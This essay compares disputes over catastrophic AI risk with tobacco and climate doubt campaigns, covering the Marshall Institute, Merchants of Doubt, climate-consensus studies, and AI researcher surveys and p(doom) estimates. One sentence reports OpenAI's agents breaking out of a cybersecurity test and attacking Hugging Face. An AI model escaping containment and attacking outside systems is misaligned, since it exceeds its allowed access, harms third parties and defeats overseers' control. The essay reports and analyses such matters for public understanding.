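# Do disputes over AI risk resemble battles between scientific consensus and contrarians?

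## The Marshall Institute and the pattern it stands for

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Specialists disagree widely about how large that chance is. Some of the best-known researchers in the field think it is large enough to justify binding rules on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Others with comparable reputations regard it as speculation, or as a distraction from harms that AI already causes. Governments are still deciding whether to regulate, so each camp has a stake in how the public sees the other, and both cite the same history. People who fear a catastrophe liken the doubters to the scientists who once defended cigarettes and fossil fuels. Doubters reply that interested donors and companies are funding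 the warnings. The George C. Marshall Institute, a small American think tank, is the organisation most often used to represent this history.

### From missile defence to climate

Three physicists founded the institute in 1984, late in careers built on Cold War science. Robert Jastrow, an astrophysicist, had set up NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies. William Nierenberg had worked on the atomic bomb and later directed the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California. Frederick Seitz, a solid-state physicist, had been president of the US National Academy of Sciences. According to Oreskes (2015), in *From nuclear winter to climate change*, their first aim was to defend the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against Soviet missiles, popularly known as Star Wars. Most American scientists and engineers opposed the plan. The founders responded that there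 was a real scientific debate and that the media therefore owed the dissenting side equal time.

The demand for equal time worked, and they used it again, first against research on nuclear winter (the prediction that a nuclear war would chill the planet) and then against climate science. In 1989 the institute opened a climate programme and published a report arguing that cycles in the sun's intensity would cancel out any warming from greenhouse gases. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, rejected that argument, but officials under the first President Bush used the report to press for a milder climate policy. This account comes from *George C. Marshall Institute (GMI)*, a profile on DeSmog, a campaigning website that tracks climate denial. Its choice of facts is hostile to the institute, but it quotes the institute's own documents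 at length.

The Marshall Institute closed in 2015. The Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington announced that it would take over the institute's research on missile defence but not continue its work on energy and climate (CSIS 2015). Several of the people who had done the climate work continued it as a new group, the CO2 Coalition. William Happer, a physicist on the institute's board, complained that Exxon now gave its money to universities instead. InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups, also reports that the institute had trouble raising funds because of its unpopular positions on climate.

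### What the tobacco companies had worked out

The method was older than the institute. When studies in the early 1950s tied smoking to cancer, the cigarette companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which spent heavily on its own research and used it to contest the evidence. The companies couldn't prove cigarettes safe, but they didn't need to, because they could delay restrictions as long as smokers, reporters and legislators believed that scientists still disagreed. The page for a podcast interview, *Naomi Oreskes – Merchants of Doubt* (2010), quotes the line "Doubt is our product" from an internal industry memo, a phrase that has come to stand for the whole approach.

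The approach relied on ordinary features of science and journalism. Honest studies report their margins of error, and a publicist can present any margin of error as an open question. Reporters also habitually quoted two sides. Yale Climate Connections (2010) quotes the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway complaining that the press described the smoking debate as "unsettled long after scientists had concluded otherwise."

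In the early 1990s, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was about to classify second-hand smoke as a proven carcinogen. The tobacco companies decided to attack regulatory science in general, according to Conway in KQED's *“Merchants of Doubt” Traces Roots of Denial*. Philip Morris created a front group, the Advancement of Sound Science Coalition. The Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying body, paid for a 1993 report against the EPA by the lawyer Kent Jeffries and S. Fred Singer, a physicist known for his work on rockets and satellites. Oreskes looked for evidence that government scientists had exaggerated, as they were accused of doing, and found the reverse. The independent reviewers unanimously endorsed the classification and thought the agency's draft had understated the danger to children.

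### How one book joined the two stories

In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), Oreskes, then at the University of California, San Diego, and Conway, a historian at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, link the tobacco dispute to the Marshall Institute through a handful of men. Seitz received large sums from the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds for research at Rockefeller University, then helped to found the institute and campaigned with it against climate science. Singer moved from ozone to second-hand smoke to global warming. Oreskes and Conway follow these men, with Jastrow and Nierenberg, through seven disputes: smoking, missile defence together with nuclear winter, acid rain, the ozone hole, second-hand smoke, climate change, and a late attempt to rehabilitate the pesticide DDT. In every dispute, the dissenters opposed what most specialists had concluded, and their position favoured less regulation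 or a larger arsenal.

Oreskes and Conway hold that the four scientists were Cold Warriors who had spent their lives opposing communism, came to see environmental regulation as a back door to it, and could not accept evidence that free markets had caused serious harm. "We don't think the scientists were in this for the money," Conway said in a talk reported by KQED. Singer described a similar motive of his own when he wrote about second-hand smoke, warning that unless someone carefully limited the government's power to regulate dangers, there would be no end to its control over people's lives. Many readers nonetheless thought the motive was money. The Christian Science Monitor's review of *Merchants of Doubt*, from the year the book was published, describes "mercenary scientists" who partnered with tobacco and chemical companies.

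### When corporate money arrived

The institute's accounts support what Conway says, at least for its early years. For more than a decade its directors accepted money only from private foundations and individuals, to avoid a conflict of interest, meaning a financial or career stake that could bias a judgement, whether or not it does. They dropped that rule in the late 1990s, and DeSmog reproduces their notice explaining the change. Their first corporate grant came from the Exxon Education Foundation, when the climate programme was already about ten years old.

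The oil money was also not large when it came. A table drawn from company reports and tax forms in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *ExxonMobil Foundation & Corporate Giving to Climate Change Denier & Obstructionist Organizations* (2015) shows that ExxonMobil gave the institute $865,000 between 1998 and 2014, with $715,000 of that before 2007 and nothing in 2014. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, another Washington think tank, got more than twice as much. DeSmog's list of the institute's donors, which the site warns it has not fully checked, totals about $11.7 million. Two conservative funders, the Bradley Foundation and the Sarah Scaife Foundation, gave nearly three quarters of it, and ExxonMobil and its foundation gave about 7 per cent.

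These figures don't rule out that the institute served an interest. Oreskes points out that many of the conservative foundations behind such groups drew their wealth from oil and other fossil fuels, so it is hard to separate ideological funding from funding by interested parties. Seitz also had tobacco funding, whatever the institute's own rules were. The institute's ties to industry later grew closer when William O'Keefe, who had been a senior figure at the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, became its chief executive. But the founders adopted their position on climate before the oil company's money arrived, which suggests that ExxonMobil found allies who already agreed with it rather than paying them to express doubt.

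From early on, the dissenters, like their critics, accused the other side of being influenced by money. In 1989 Singer suggested that the scientists warning about the ozone layer were after prestige, research grants and press conferences. The Marshall Institute later published a count of what charitable foundations had spent on climate work, which came to at least $125 million over three years, given to almost 300 think tanks, universities and other bodies. Both are early versions of an accusation now common in the AI debate, that donors or companies with a stake in the issue produce or amplify the warnings.

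### What historians have objected to

*Roundtable Review of Merchants of Doubt* (Hamblin, 2011), published a year after the book, collects responses from four historians and a reply from Oreskes and Conway. All four historians accepted the book's central claim that a few scientists had created an appearance of controversy where specialists largely agreed. Their objections were to its explanation of why this happened.

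Spencer Weart, a historian of physics and of climate science, called the book a "prosecutor's case", though a convincing one. He thought that by keeping to a narrow line from tobacco to climate, Oreskes and Conway had passed over the long political split among American physicists, which began with the decision to build the hydrogen bomb and deepened over nuclear fallout, anti-missile systems, Vietnam and nuclear power. Against that background, Seitz and his colleagues look more like veterans of one faction than men who changed sides late in life. Neil Maher was persuaded that the men had sown doubt on purpose, but he responded "Maybe, but maybe not" to the explanation that fear of creeping socialism drove them. He also asked why this had happened mainly in the United States.

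Ronald Doel warned against stereotypes and gave a good example. J. Laurence Kulp, a geochemist, wrote a report in the 1980s for the Reagan administration that played down acid rain. Oreskes and Conway introduce him as a man of conservative religious views whom colleagues called a "theochemist". Doel agrees that the report was misleading, but he found that the nickname came from graduate students thirty years earlier, and that Kulp had spent part of his career defending carbon dating and evolution against his fellow evangelicals. Doel worries that once a historian has sorted people into truth-seekers and ideologues, nobody learns why a competent scientist came to weigh a risk differently.

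The sharpest dispute over evidence concerns Nierenberg. In 1983, before the institute existed, he chaired a National Academy panel on climate change, and Oreskes and Conway argue that he shaped its report to make warming look manageable. His son Nicolas and two co-authors published a long rejoinder in 2010, arguing that his views matched those of the other scientists on the panel. Weart wrote that documents show Nierenberg helped soften the summary of a separate report on acid rain that same year, at the administration's wish. He found no such proof for the climate report, but thought it reasonable to infer from the acid rain case that Nierenberg had softened it too.

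Mark Carey objected more generally that the book shows political and economic pressures at work on the dissenters and hardly any on the scientists they attacked, as though public research funding and peer review were free of politics. Oreskes and Conway replied that peer review guarantees nothing and that there had been legitimate uncertainties in each of their cases. They claimed only that the peer-reviewed literature is the best available statement of what scientists know. They also rejected the idea that their book was about corporations, noting that the earliest coordinated corporate campaign against carbon regulation they could identify dated from 1989, six years after Nierenberg's panel reported.

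### Five features

The two stories together form a pattern with five features, which are worth separating because the cigarette companies and the Marshall Institute do not fit all of them equally well.

1. Nearly all the relevant specialists accept a stated finding, on evidence they have examined. This is what scientific consensus means, and a contrarian is a scientist who publicly rejects one; where there is no consensus, the word does not apply. Smoking and climate change meet this condition. Missile defence is a murkier case. Weart describes a consensus among physicists that the shield could not work, whereas Oreskes says that most scientists opposed it because it would upset the nuclear balance. That second objection is a judgement about strategy, on which physicists have no special authority.

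2. The dissenters are few and eminent, and mostly come from outside the speciality. None of the institute's founders was a cancer researcher or an atmospheric chemist, and Oreskes and Conway think that men who claimed expertise in both should have made reporters suspicious. Being an outsider does not make a person wrong. It does mean that their reputation was earned on other questions and tells the public little about this one.

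3. Money comes from interests that regulation would hurt. The cigarette companies are the clear example. The institute fits only from the late 1990s, and then in part.

4. The dissenters aim their arguments at the press and lawmakers, and delay results. It is fairly easy to establish whom someone was addressing: the demand for equal time went to editors, and the 1989 report reached the White House. Showing that the campaign caused the delay is much harder. Oreskes and Conway treat the long gap between settled science and government action as evidence, on its face, that the doubt worked. Maher finished the book unsure how it had worked, and Oreskes herself lists inertia, vested interests and power among the other reasons for inaction on climate.

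5. There is evidence that the speakers or their funders knew better. For tobacco it is abundant, largely because lawsuits in the 1990s forced the companies to open their files, and researchers can now search more than fifty million of the documents. For the institute the best item is a confession by Matthew Crawford, a former executive director. He wrote in 2009 that the job sometimes required him to "reason backward, from desired conclusion to suitable premise", and that he had made arguments he did not fully believe. That is damaging, but it concerns a later employee. Nothing comparable has surfaced about the founders, who may well have believed what they told the public.

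Bad faith is easy to confuse with manufactured doubt, which is public doubt promoted to prevent regulation rather than to find out what is true. A sincere person can promote doubt for that purpose. Singer openly feared government control, and he may have believed what he wrote about second-hand smoke. Showing that a speaker wanted to stop a law therefore does not show that he was lying. Proving bad faith requires evidence like the tobacco files.

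## How far experts agree: climate science and AI compared

The word "contrarian" only fits someone who rejects a consensus, so the comparison with the Marshall Institute depends first on what share of the relevant specialists accept the disputed claim. Climate researchers have measured this repeatedly, partly because the campaigns of doubt made it a public question. Some classified published papers and others asked scientists directly. For AI, almost all the evidence comes from surveys, and most of these concern the probability of a future event, whereas the climate studies concern the cause of warming that has already happened.

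### Counting climate papers

Oreskes made the first well-known count, six years before *Merchants of Doubt*. For *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* (2004), a short essay in *Science*, she searched a database for "global climate change" and collected 928 abstracts published in refereed journals between 1993 and 2003. She sorted them by their position on the statement that most of the recent warming probably came from human emissions of greenhouse gases. Three quarters of the abstracts accepted the statement, explicitly or implicitly, and none rejected it. The rest dealt with research methods or ancient climates and took no position.

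John Cook and colleagues repeated the exercise on a much larger scale in *Quantifying the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming in the Scientific Literature* (2013). Volunteers rated 11,944 abstracts from 1991 to 2011 for their position on whether humans are causing global warming. They classed 32.6 per cent as endorsing the idea, 0.7 per cent as rejecting it and 0.3 per cent as uncertain. The other 66.4 per cent took no position. The famous 97 per cent figure is the share of endorsements among the abstracts that took a position.

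Opponents of climate policy have often criticised Cook and colleagues for setting aside two thirds of their sample. The defence is that scientists seldom restate what their readers already accept. A botanist who studies earlier flowering doesn't use a short abstract to argue that humans caused the warming. Cook and colleagues checked this by asking the papers' authors to rate their own work, and about 1,200 of them, or 14 per cent, did so. They rated the full papers, and found that only about 36 per cent took no position and that 97 per cent of the rest endorsed human causation. The economist Richard Tol disputed the rating procedure in a 2014 reanalysis, though he agreed that the literature overwhelmingly supports human causation.

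In *Greater than 99% Consensus on Human Caused Climate Change in the Peer-Reviewed Scientific Literature* (2021), Mark Lynas, Benjamin Houlton and Simon Perry examined newer papers. They drew 3,000 at random from 88,125 climate papers published since 2012 and found four that were sceptical. To calculate their percentage, they counted every paper that did not reject human causation as consistent with it, a looser rule than Cook's. The choice of rule hardly matters here, because endorsements outnumbered the sceptical papers by more than two hundred to one.

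### Asking climate scientists

A count of papers gives more weight to people who publish more, and it depends on the judgement of the raters. Surveys avoid both problems but depend on who replies. For *Examining the Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* (2009), Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman asked 10,257 earth scientists whether human activity is a significant factor in changing global temperatures. Of the 3,146 who replied, 82 per cent said yes. The widely quoted figure of 97 per cent comes from a small group within that survey: 75 of the 77 respondents who named climate science as their speciality and had recently published mainly on climate change said yes. Krista Myers and colleagues surveyed a larger group of climate experts for *Consensus revisited* (2021). Of the 2,780 geoscientists in their survey, 91 per cent agreed that humans are causing the warming, as did almost 99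 per cent of the 153 confirmed climate experts.

Agreement rose with expertise in both surveys, and among the most expert respondents it matched the level found by counting papers. The methods have different weaknesses, so they are unlikely to have all erred towards the same answer.

Climate scientists agree much less about forecasts. In 2024 the Guardian journalist Damian Carrington asked 843 lead authors and review editors of Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports how much warming they expected this century. Of the 380 who replied, more than three quarters expected at least 2.5 degrees, almost half expected at least 3, and 6 per cent thought the world would stay within 1.5. Surveyors mostly ask AI researchers for forecasts too, so some of the gap in agreement between the two fields comes from the questions. Still, the climate forecasts fall within a few degrees of each other,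 and the forecasters share a physical theory of why the planet warms.

### What AI researchers answered

The longest series of AI surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley led by Katja Grace, which surveyed researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2023 round, which invited around 20,000 people who had published at six leading conferences and journals. Of these, 2,778 took part. About half of the participants, chosen at random, received the general question, which asked how likely it was that progress in AI would lead to human extinction or to a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The question covers two of the three outcomes that make up catastrophic AI risk and leaves out mass death short of extinction.

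The 1,321 answers had a median of 5 per cent, meaning at least half the respondents put the risk at 5 per cent or more. The mean was higher, at 16.2 per cent, because a minority gave very large numbers. Individual answers ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which reuses the data. On the general question, 47 per cent of respondents put the risk at 10 per cent or more.

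AI Impacts ran the next round of its survey in December 2024 and released the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The project describes this as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although its own 2023 round had 2,778 respondents. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the team sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies (about 10 per cent) and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. On the general question, the median estimate had risen to 10 per cent and the mean to 18.3. Across all wordings of the question, 51 per cent of 1,489 respondents put the risk at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more. The Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, from SMARTmania, gives the same median, rounded mean and number of answers.

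Other surveys have produced lower figures. In a 2022 survey of 327 language-processing researchers, cited by Grace and colleagues, 36 per cent agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 64 per cent disagreed. Researchers who answered a 2019 survey gave a median probability of 2 per cent to extremely bad long-run outcomes, such as extinction. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, gave a median probability of 0.38 per cent to AI-caused extinction by 2100.

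### How the wording moves the answers

The wording of a question can change the answers in logically inconsistent ways. In the 2023 survey, another random quarter of the respondents received a narrower question, about the chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or the same kind of disempowerment. Loss of control is only one route to that outcome, so this probability cannot be higher than the general one. Yet the median answer was 10 per cent, double the median on the general question. Naming a mechanism probably made the outcome easier to picture. A third version limited the general question to the next hundred years, and the share answering 10 per cent or more fell to 41 per cent, a change in the expected direction.

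The format of a question also affects the answers. Grace and colleagues asked all respondents to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and then to divide 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. Extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction, received a mean of 9 per cent. That is little more than half the mean on the general extinction question, although respondents had just been told to assume very powerful AI. Dividing a fixed total among five outcomes leaves less for each than asking about one outcome alone. Wording had an even larger effect on estimated dates. Respondents gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but gave the same chance that every occupation would be automated by 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a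 review of forecasting methods, uses this 69-year gap as its example of a framing effect.

People also answer in round numbers. Most respondents who think a risk is small but real write 1, 5 or 10 per cent, so the median moves in jumps. In 2023, 47 per cent of respondents to the general question put the risk at 10 per cent or more, which left the median at 5. A shift of little more than three percentage points would have pushed it to 10. The doubling of the median between 2023 and 2024 may therefore reflect a modest change of opinion. Pooling the three wordings for each year gives a steadier comparison, in which the share answering 10 per cent or more rose from about 46 or 47 per cent in 2023 to 51 per cent in 2024.

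Round numbers also make the difference between "more than 10 per cent" and "at least 10 per cent" important, and Grace and colleagues use both phrases for the same figures. The 51 per cent reported for the control question must be the share who answered at least 10, because the median answer was exactly 10 and would have been higher if 51 per cent had answered more than that.

A more basic doubt is whether respondents mean the small probabilities they give. Few people are used to working with tiny probabilities, so someone who thinks extinction extremely unlikely may write 5 per cent when 0.01 per cent would be closer to what they believe. AI Impacts lists this objection among the criticisms of its surveys. The problem would affect the median more than the larger answers, since someone who writes 25 per cent is unlikely to mean 0.01 per cent. At least a quarter of the 2024 respondents gave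 answers as large as 25 per cent.

### Who answers, and who doesn't

A tenth of the invited researchers replied in 2024. Their answers alone tell us very little about the other nine tenths. If everyone who didn't reply put the risk below 10 per cent, about 5 per cent of the whole group would put it at 10 per cent or above. If they all put it at 10 per cent or above, the share would be about 95 per cent. Narrowing that range requires an argument that the people who replied resemble those who didn't.

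Critics have given reasons to think they differ. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports several, all about the 2023 round. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), declined to take part after reading the questions, because he thought many of them came from the perspective of people who already feared extinction. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation, as she does most unsolicited email. She suspected that the sample leaned towards junior researchers and pointed out that it omitted the main AI ethics conferences. The article also reports that AI Impacts has taken money from Open Philanthropy and other funders connected to effective altruism, a movement that regards AI as one of the main threats to human survival.

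Grace answers such criticism in some detail in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", not risks, and the team paid respondents. About 95 per cent of people who answered at least one question reached the end, so few can have left in protest when extinction came up. Seniority made little difference to the answers, which counts against Mitchell's suspicion. Grace also says that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, which leaves little incentive to please funders, but outsiders can't verify her account of her own motives.

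Her best evidence comes from respondents with no particular interest in the subject. Those who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of machines smarter than humans gave the same median risk as everyone else, 5 per cent. Worried specialists may well have been keener to take part, but that cannot explain the median among people who had given the subject little thought.

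The result could be too high if people who share Dietterich's view chose not to take part. From a tiny informal poll, Grace guesses that perhaps a tenth of those who did not reply had refused because of their opinions, and she doubts that it was that many. A tenth would be about 8.5 per cent of the researchers invited in 2023. If all of them put the risk near zero, and everybody else resembled the respondents, the share who put the risk at 10 per cent or more would fall from 47 to about 43 per cent. Many more refusals would lower the figure substantially, but critics have not shown that they happened.

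Selection could also work the other way, since surveys of AI researchers may overrepresent people who are optimistic about their field's potential, as the 2026 review of forecasting methods warns. Portfolio reports that the 2024 sample probably contains too few researchers from frontier developers, because these companies now publish less at the six venues. Nobody knows which way that biases the answers. Some employees of those companies are alarmed. The Czech report describes interviews that Palisade Research, a non-profit, published with twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving put the chance of extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda put it at 10 per cent or more, a number he called absurdly high. But Palisade found its interviewees through personal contacts, the people who agreed were mostly those with something to say, and members of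 safety teams are heavily represented.

The choice of audience can change a survey's average considerably. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people who had chosen to attend a discussion of the topic at Harvard. Before the event, their mean answer to a slightly altered version of the general question was 50.5 per cent, against 16.2 per cent for the AI researchers. Self-selection was probably the largest cause of the gap but not the only one, because the organisers had added a condition about "unimpeded" development and replaced free answers with ranges, and more than two years had passed between the surveys.

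### Asking about worries instead of probabilities

In a survey published in 2025, Cian O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries a single open question, "What worries you most about AI?", rather than asking for probabilities, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* Only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main worry, according to Portfolio. Grace, who was defending a rival survey, points out that this one had a response rate of 4 per cent and that the team apparently excluded a fifth of the completed answers. By her figures, her own survey had a higher response rate.

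The low number is mostly due to the question asked. Somebody who gives extinction a 10 per cent chance can still worry more about something nearly certain, such as a flood of fake videos. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 83 per cent of researchers thought that AI-made false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, while 46 and 43 per cent said the same of the two scenarios in which powerful AI has the wrong goals. People also express more concern when they choose from a list of answers than when they write their own. Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers online in October 2026 which danger would be greatest over the next ten years, and 20.4 per cent chose AI systems pursuing goals that their designers did not intend, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report.

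In studies of AI risk, "catastrophic" can describe harm much milder than extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. The 272 participants judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if policies stayed as they were. The threshold for catastrophe was, for example, more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in losses, so a respondent could expect a catastrophe without expecting mass death. Hurricane Katrina passed the financial threshold in 2005.

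*Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a summary of a survey on AI and national security by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), reports that 61 per cent of respondents put the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to push for American leadership. Respondents chose their own thresholds, so the figure reflects their tolerance for risk as much as their estimates of its size. Within that 61 per cent, one person could have set the threshold at 1 per cent and another at 50 per cent.

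### Should development slow down?

Policy questions divide AI researchers further. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, respondents chose the pace of progress that would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Slower progress was the choice of 35 per cent, while 27 per cent chose the current speed and 39 per cent chose faster. By the end of 2024, 34 per cent chose slower and 34 per cent faster, and support for "much slower" had grown from 5 to 9 per cent. In a survey covered by Tech Brew (2025), four in ten researchers opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29 per cent supported it. TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute* reports that 70 per cent of the 475 people in an AAAI survey opposed halting research on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. According to The Decoder, two thirds of the respondents worked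 in universities and just over half were in North America.

These results look contradictory mainly because the options differ. A researcher can oppose both racing ahead and halting, and be content with the present speed.

In November 2026, Sandle wrote in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This is probably the Cybernews survey, in which 39.2 per cent wanted to slow work on the most advanced systems and 15.7 per cent wanted to pause it, together 54.9 per cent. Another 25.5 per cent wanted to keep the present pace. With 103 respondents, the margin of error would be about ten points either way even for a random sample, so the true share in favour of slowing or pausing could easily be below half. Cybernews also included people who had contributed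 only to preprints, papers that have not yet passed peer review.

The survey's timing may also have affected the answers. It ran from 1 to 9 October, less than three months after OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, and only weeks after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slower pace. No earlier survey used the same question, so there is no way to tell how much those events changed opinion.

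### Three AI claims on the climate yardstick

A fair comparison of the two fields requires specific claims. The surveys give some support to three claims about AI: that the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment is 10 per cent or more, that this risk is not negligible, and that society should do more research on AI safety. The surveys don't directly measure the second claim, so the table uses the share of researchers who gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of 5 per cent or more.

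| Claim | Who answered | Share agreeing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human activity is changing global temperatures | 3,146 earth scientists | 82% | Doran and Zimmerman |
| The same claim | 77 active climate specialists | 97% | Doran and Zimmerman |
| Humans are causing global warming | 2,780 geoscientists | 91% | Myers and colleagues |
| The same claim | 153 climate experts | 99% | Myers and colleagues |
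| AI risk is 10% or more (general question) | 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | 47% | Grace and colleagues |
| AI risk is 10% or more (three wordings) | 1,489 AI researchers, 2024 | 51% | Portfolio |
| Extremely bad outcomes are 5% or more likely | 2,704 AI researchers, 2023 | 58% | Grace and colleagues |
| Society should prioritise AI safety research more | 1,329 AI researchers, 2023 | 70% | Grace and colleagues |
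| The same claim | AI researchers, 2024 | 72% | Portfolio |

AI researchers are split about evenly on whether the risk reaches 10 per cent, so neither side is contrarian in any sense of the word.

The claim that the risk is not negligible has more support, but how much more depends on the threshold. A threshold of 5 per cent is demanding, since most people would call even a 1 per cent chance of human extinction serious. At least 64 per cent of the 2023 respondents gave extremely bad outcomes some probability above zero. In the Cybernews survey, only 7.8 per cent thought it not at all plausible that a self-improving AI system could pose a major risk to humanity within five years. But in 2022, 64 per cent of language-processing researchers disagreed that an AI catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war was plausible. The surveys differ in wording, date and respondents' speciality, so they cannot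 show which of these explains the gap. Most AI researchers probably do not regard the risk as negligible, but the size of that majority is uncertain.

AI researchers come closest to agreement on the need for more safety research. Support rose from 49 per cent in 2016 to 70 per cent in 2023, still well short of the 91 per cent of ordinary geoscientists who accept that humans are causing global warming. Support for safety research is also a view about priorities, which someone can hold because today's systems make mistakes, without expecting any catastrophe. A standard worry about advanced AI is that a machine may do exactly what people ask instead of what they want. In 2023 most respondents rated this problem as very important or among the most important in the field, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems.

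Agreement among climate scientists rises with expertise, which complicates using climate science as a yardstick for AI. A survey of only people who specialise in catastrophic risk from AI would surely find more agreement than a broader one. But many of them chose that speciality because they were already worried, so their agreement partly reflects why they entered the field. Sceptics have said the same of climatologists, who can reply by pointing to temperature records and the chemical signature of fossil carbon in the air, which anyone with the training can examine. AI has no record of a past catastrophe to examine, and Grace and colleagues say that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

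Counts of papers cannot fill this gap either. If somebody applied Cook's method to AI, nearly all abstracts would take no position on extinction, since most report a better algorithm or a new test. The few that took a position would come mostly from people who study the danger, with a handful of rebuttals. The percentage might then come out near the climate figure, but it would mainly reflect who writes about the topic. In climate science, the papers that take a position include studies by people who measured the warming and its causes. Counting each researcher once suits the AI question better, but the judgements counted may rest on little study. Dietterich's strongest objection was that most respondents were not doing a careful risk analysis, and nothing in the survey shows that they were.

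### Published claims of agreement

The abstract of the 2023 survey mentions "broad agreement" on giving safety research more priority. Seven in ten respondents were in favour, which is broad agreement in the ordinary sense, though not scientific consensus. TIME's *Katja Grace* (2024) accurately reported that the researchers held a wide range of views on almost every question. Grace and colleagues write that concern about existential risk is "widely held within the AI research community". The figures support that, since about half the sample put the risk at 5 per cent or more in each version of the question.

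Some headlines in January 2024 presented a median survey answer as a shared opinion, announcing that researchers think there is a 5 per cent chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Half the respondents gave 5 per cent or less, many gave far higher figures, and the question covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. Portfolio treats the 2024 round more carefully and warns that such figures are expert guesses about an unprecedented risk, not based on measured frequencies.

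The opposite claim, that AI researchers are not worried, is no better supported. The UCL team's article asks in its title whether researchers are concerned about an existential threat, and answers "Our survey suggests not". But the survey asked an open question about each person's greatest worry, so it shows only that few put existential risk first. Sandle suggests that unease is "no longer confined to a small group of safety campaigners", but that has been true for years. In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, 48 per cent of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 10 per cent or more.

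Recent estimates from AI models vary less than those of the experts. When researchers put the general question to 241 language models from 33 developers, the median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. This agreement adds no independent evidence about the risk, because language models learn from human writing, which by then included many reports of the AI Impacts results.

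Both sides of the dispute over AI risk can accurately cite the 2023 survey. When the survey team asked 671 respondents how far concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstandings of AI research, 55 per cent answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". In the same survey, a majority put the chance of extinction or something similar at 5 per cent or more.

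## Why leading AI researchers disagree about catastrophe

The Marshall Institute's founders were eminent outsiders to the fields they disputed, whereas eminent AI researchers disagree about their own field. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for work on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI systems. Hinton and Bengio have warned for years that advanced AI could be catastrophic, while LeCun thinks the danger is remote.

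### Where the best-known researchers stand

Researchers call their personal estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe "p(doom)", and *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) collects a range of these estimates. Hinton told CNN in August 2026 that his was between 10 and 20 per cent, and added that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess". LeCun, who founded the company AMI Labs, also calls every estimate a wild guess, but he disagrees with Hinton about the danger, saying that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

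Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, has put the chance of catastrophe at 99.99 per cent. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10 to 25 per cent. Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning AI systems with human values at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction within ten years above 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* Scribner warns that the estimates don't all refer to the same event, since some people mean extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control.

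The sceptics have comparable credentials. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told the newspaper El País in 2024 that the idea of AI escaping control and destroying humanity was "very unlikely and speculative". Timnit Gebru, another AI researcher, regards the warnings as a diversion by people who are investing heavily in AI companies. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes both. The surveys of AI researchers show that there are many sceptics.

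### Which speciality is the relevant one?

Whether someone is an outsider depends on the speciality, and catastrophic AI risk involves at least four. Machine learning researchers know most about what future systems might be able to do. AI safety researchers study whether such systems would pursue harmful goals and resist correction. Forecasters have practice in estimating the probabilities of uncertain events. Social scientists study how companies, governments and armies behave under pressure, which matters because a catastrophe would require these institutions to fail.

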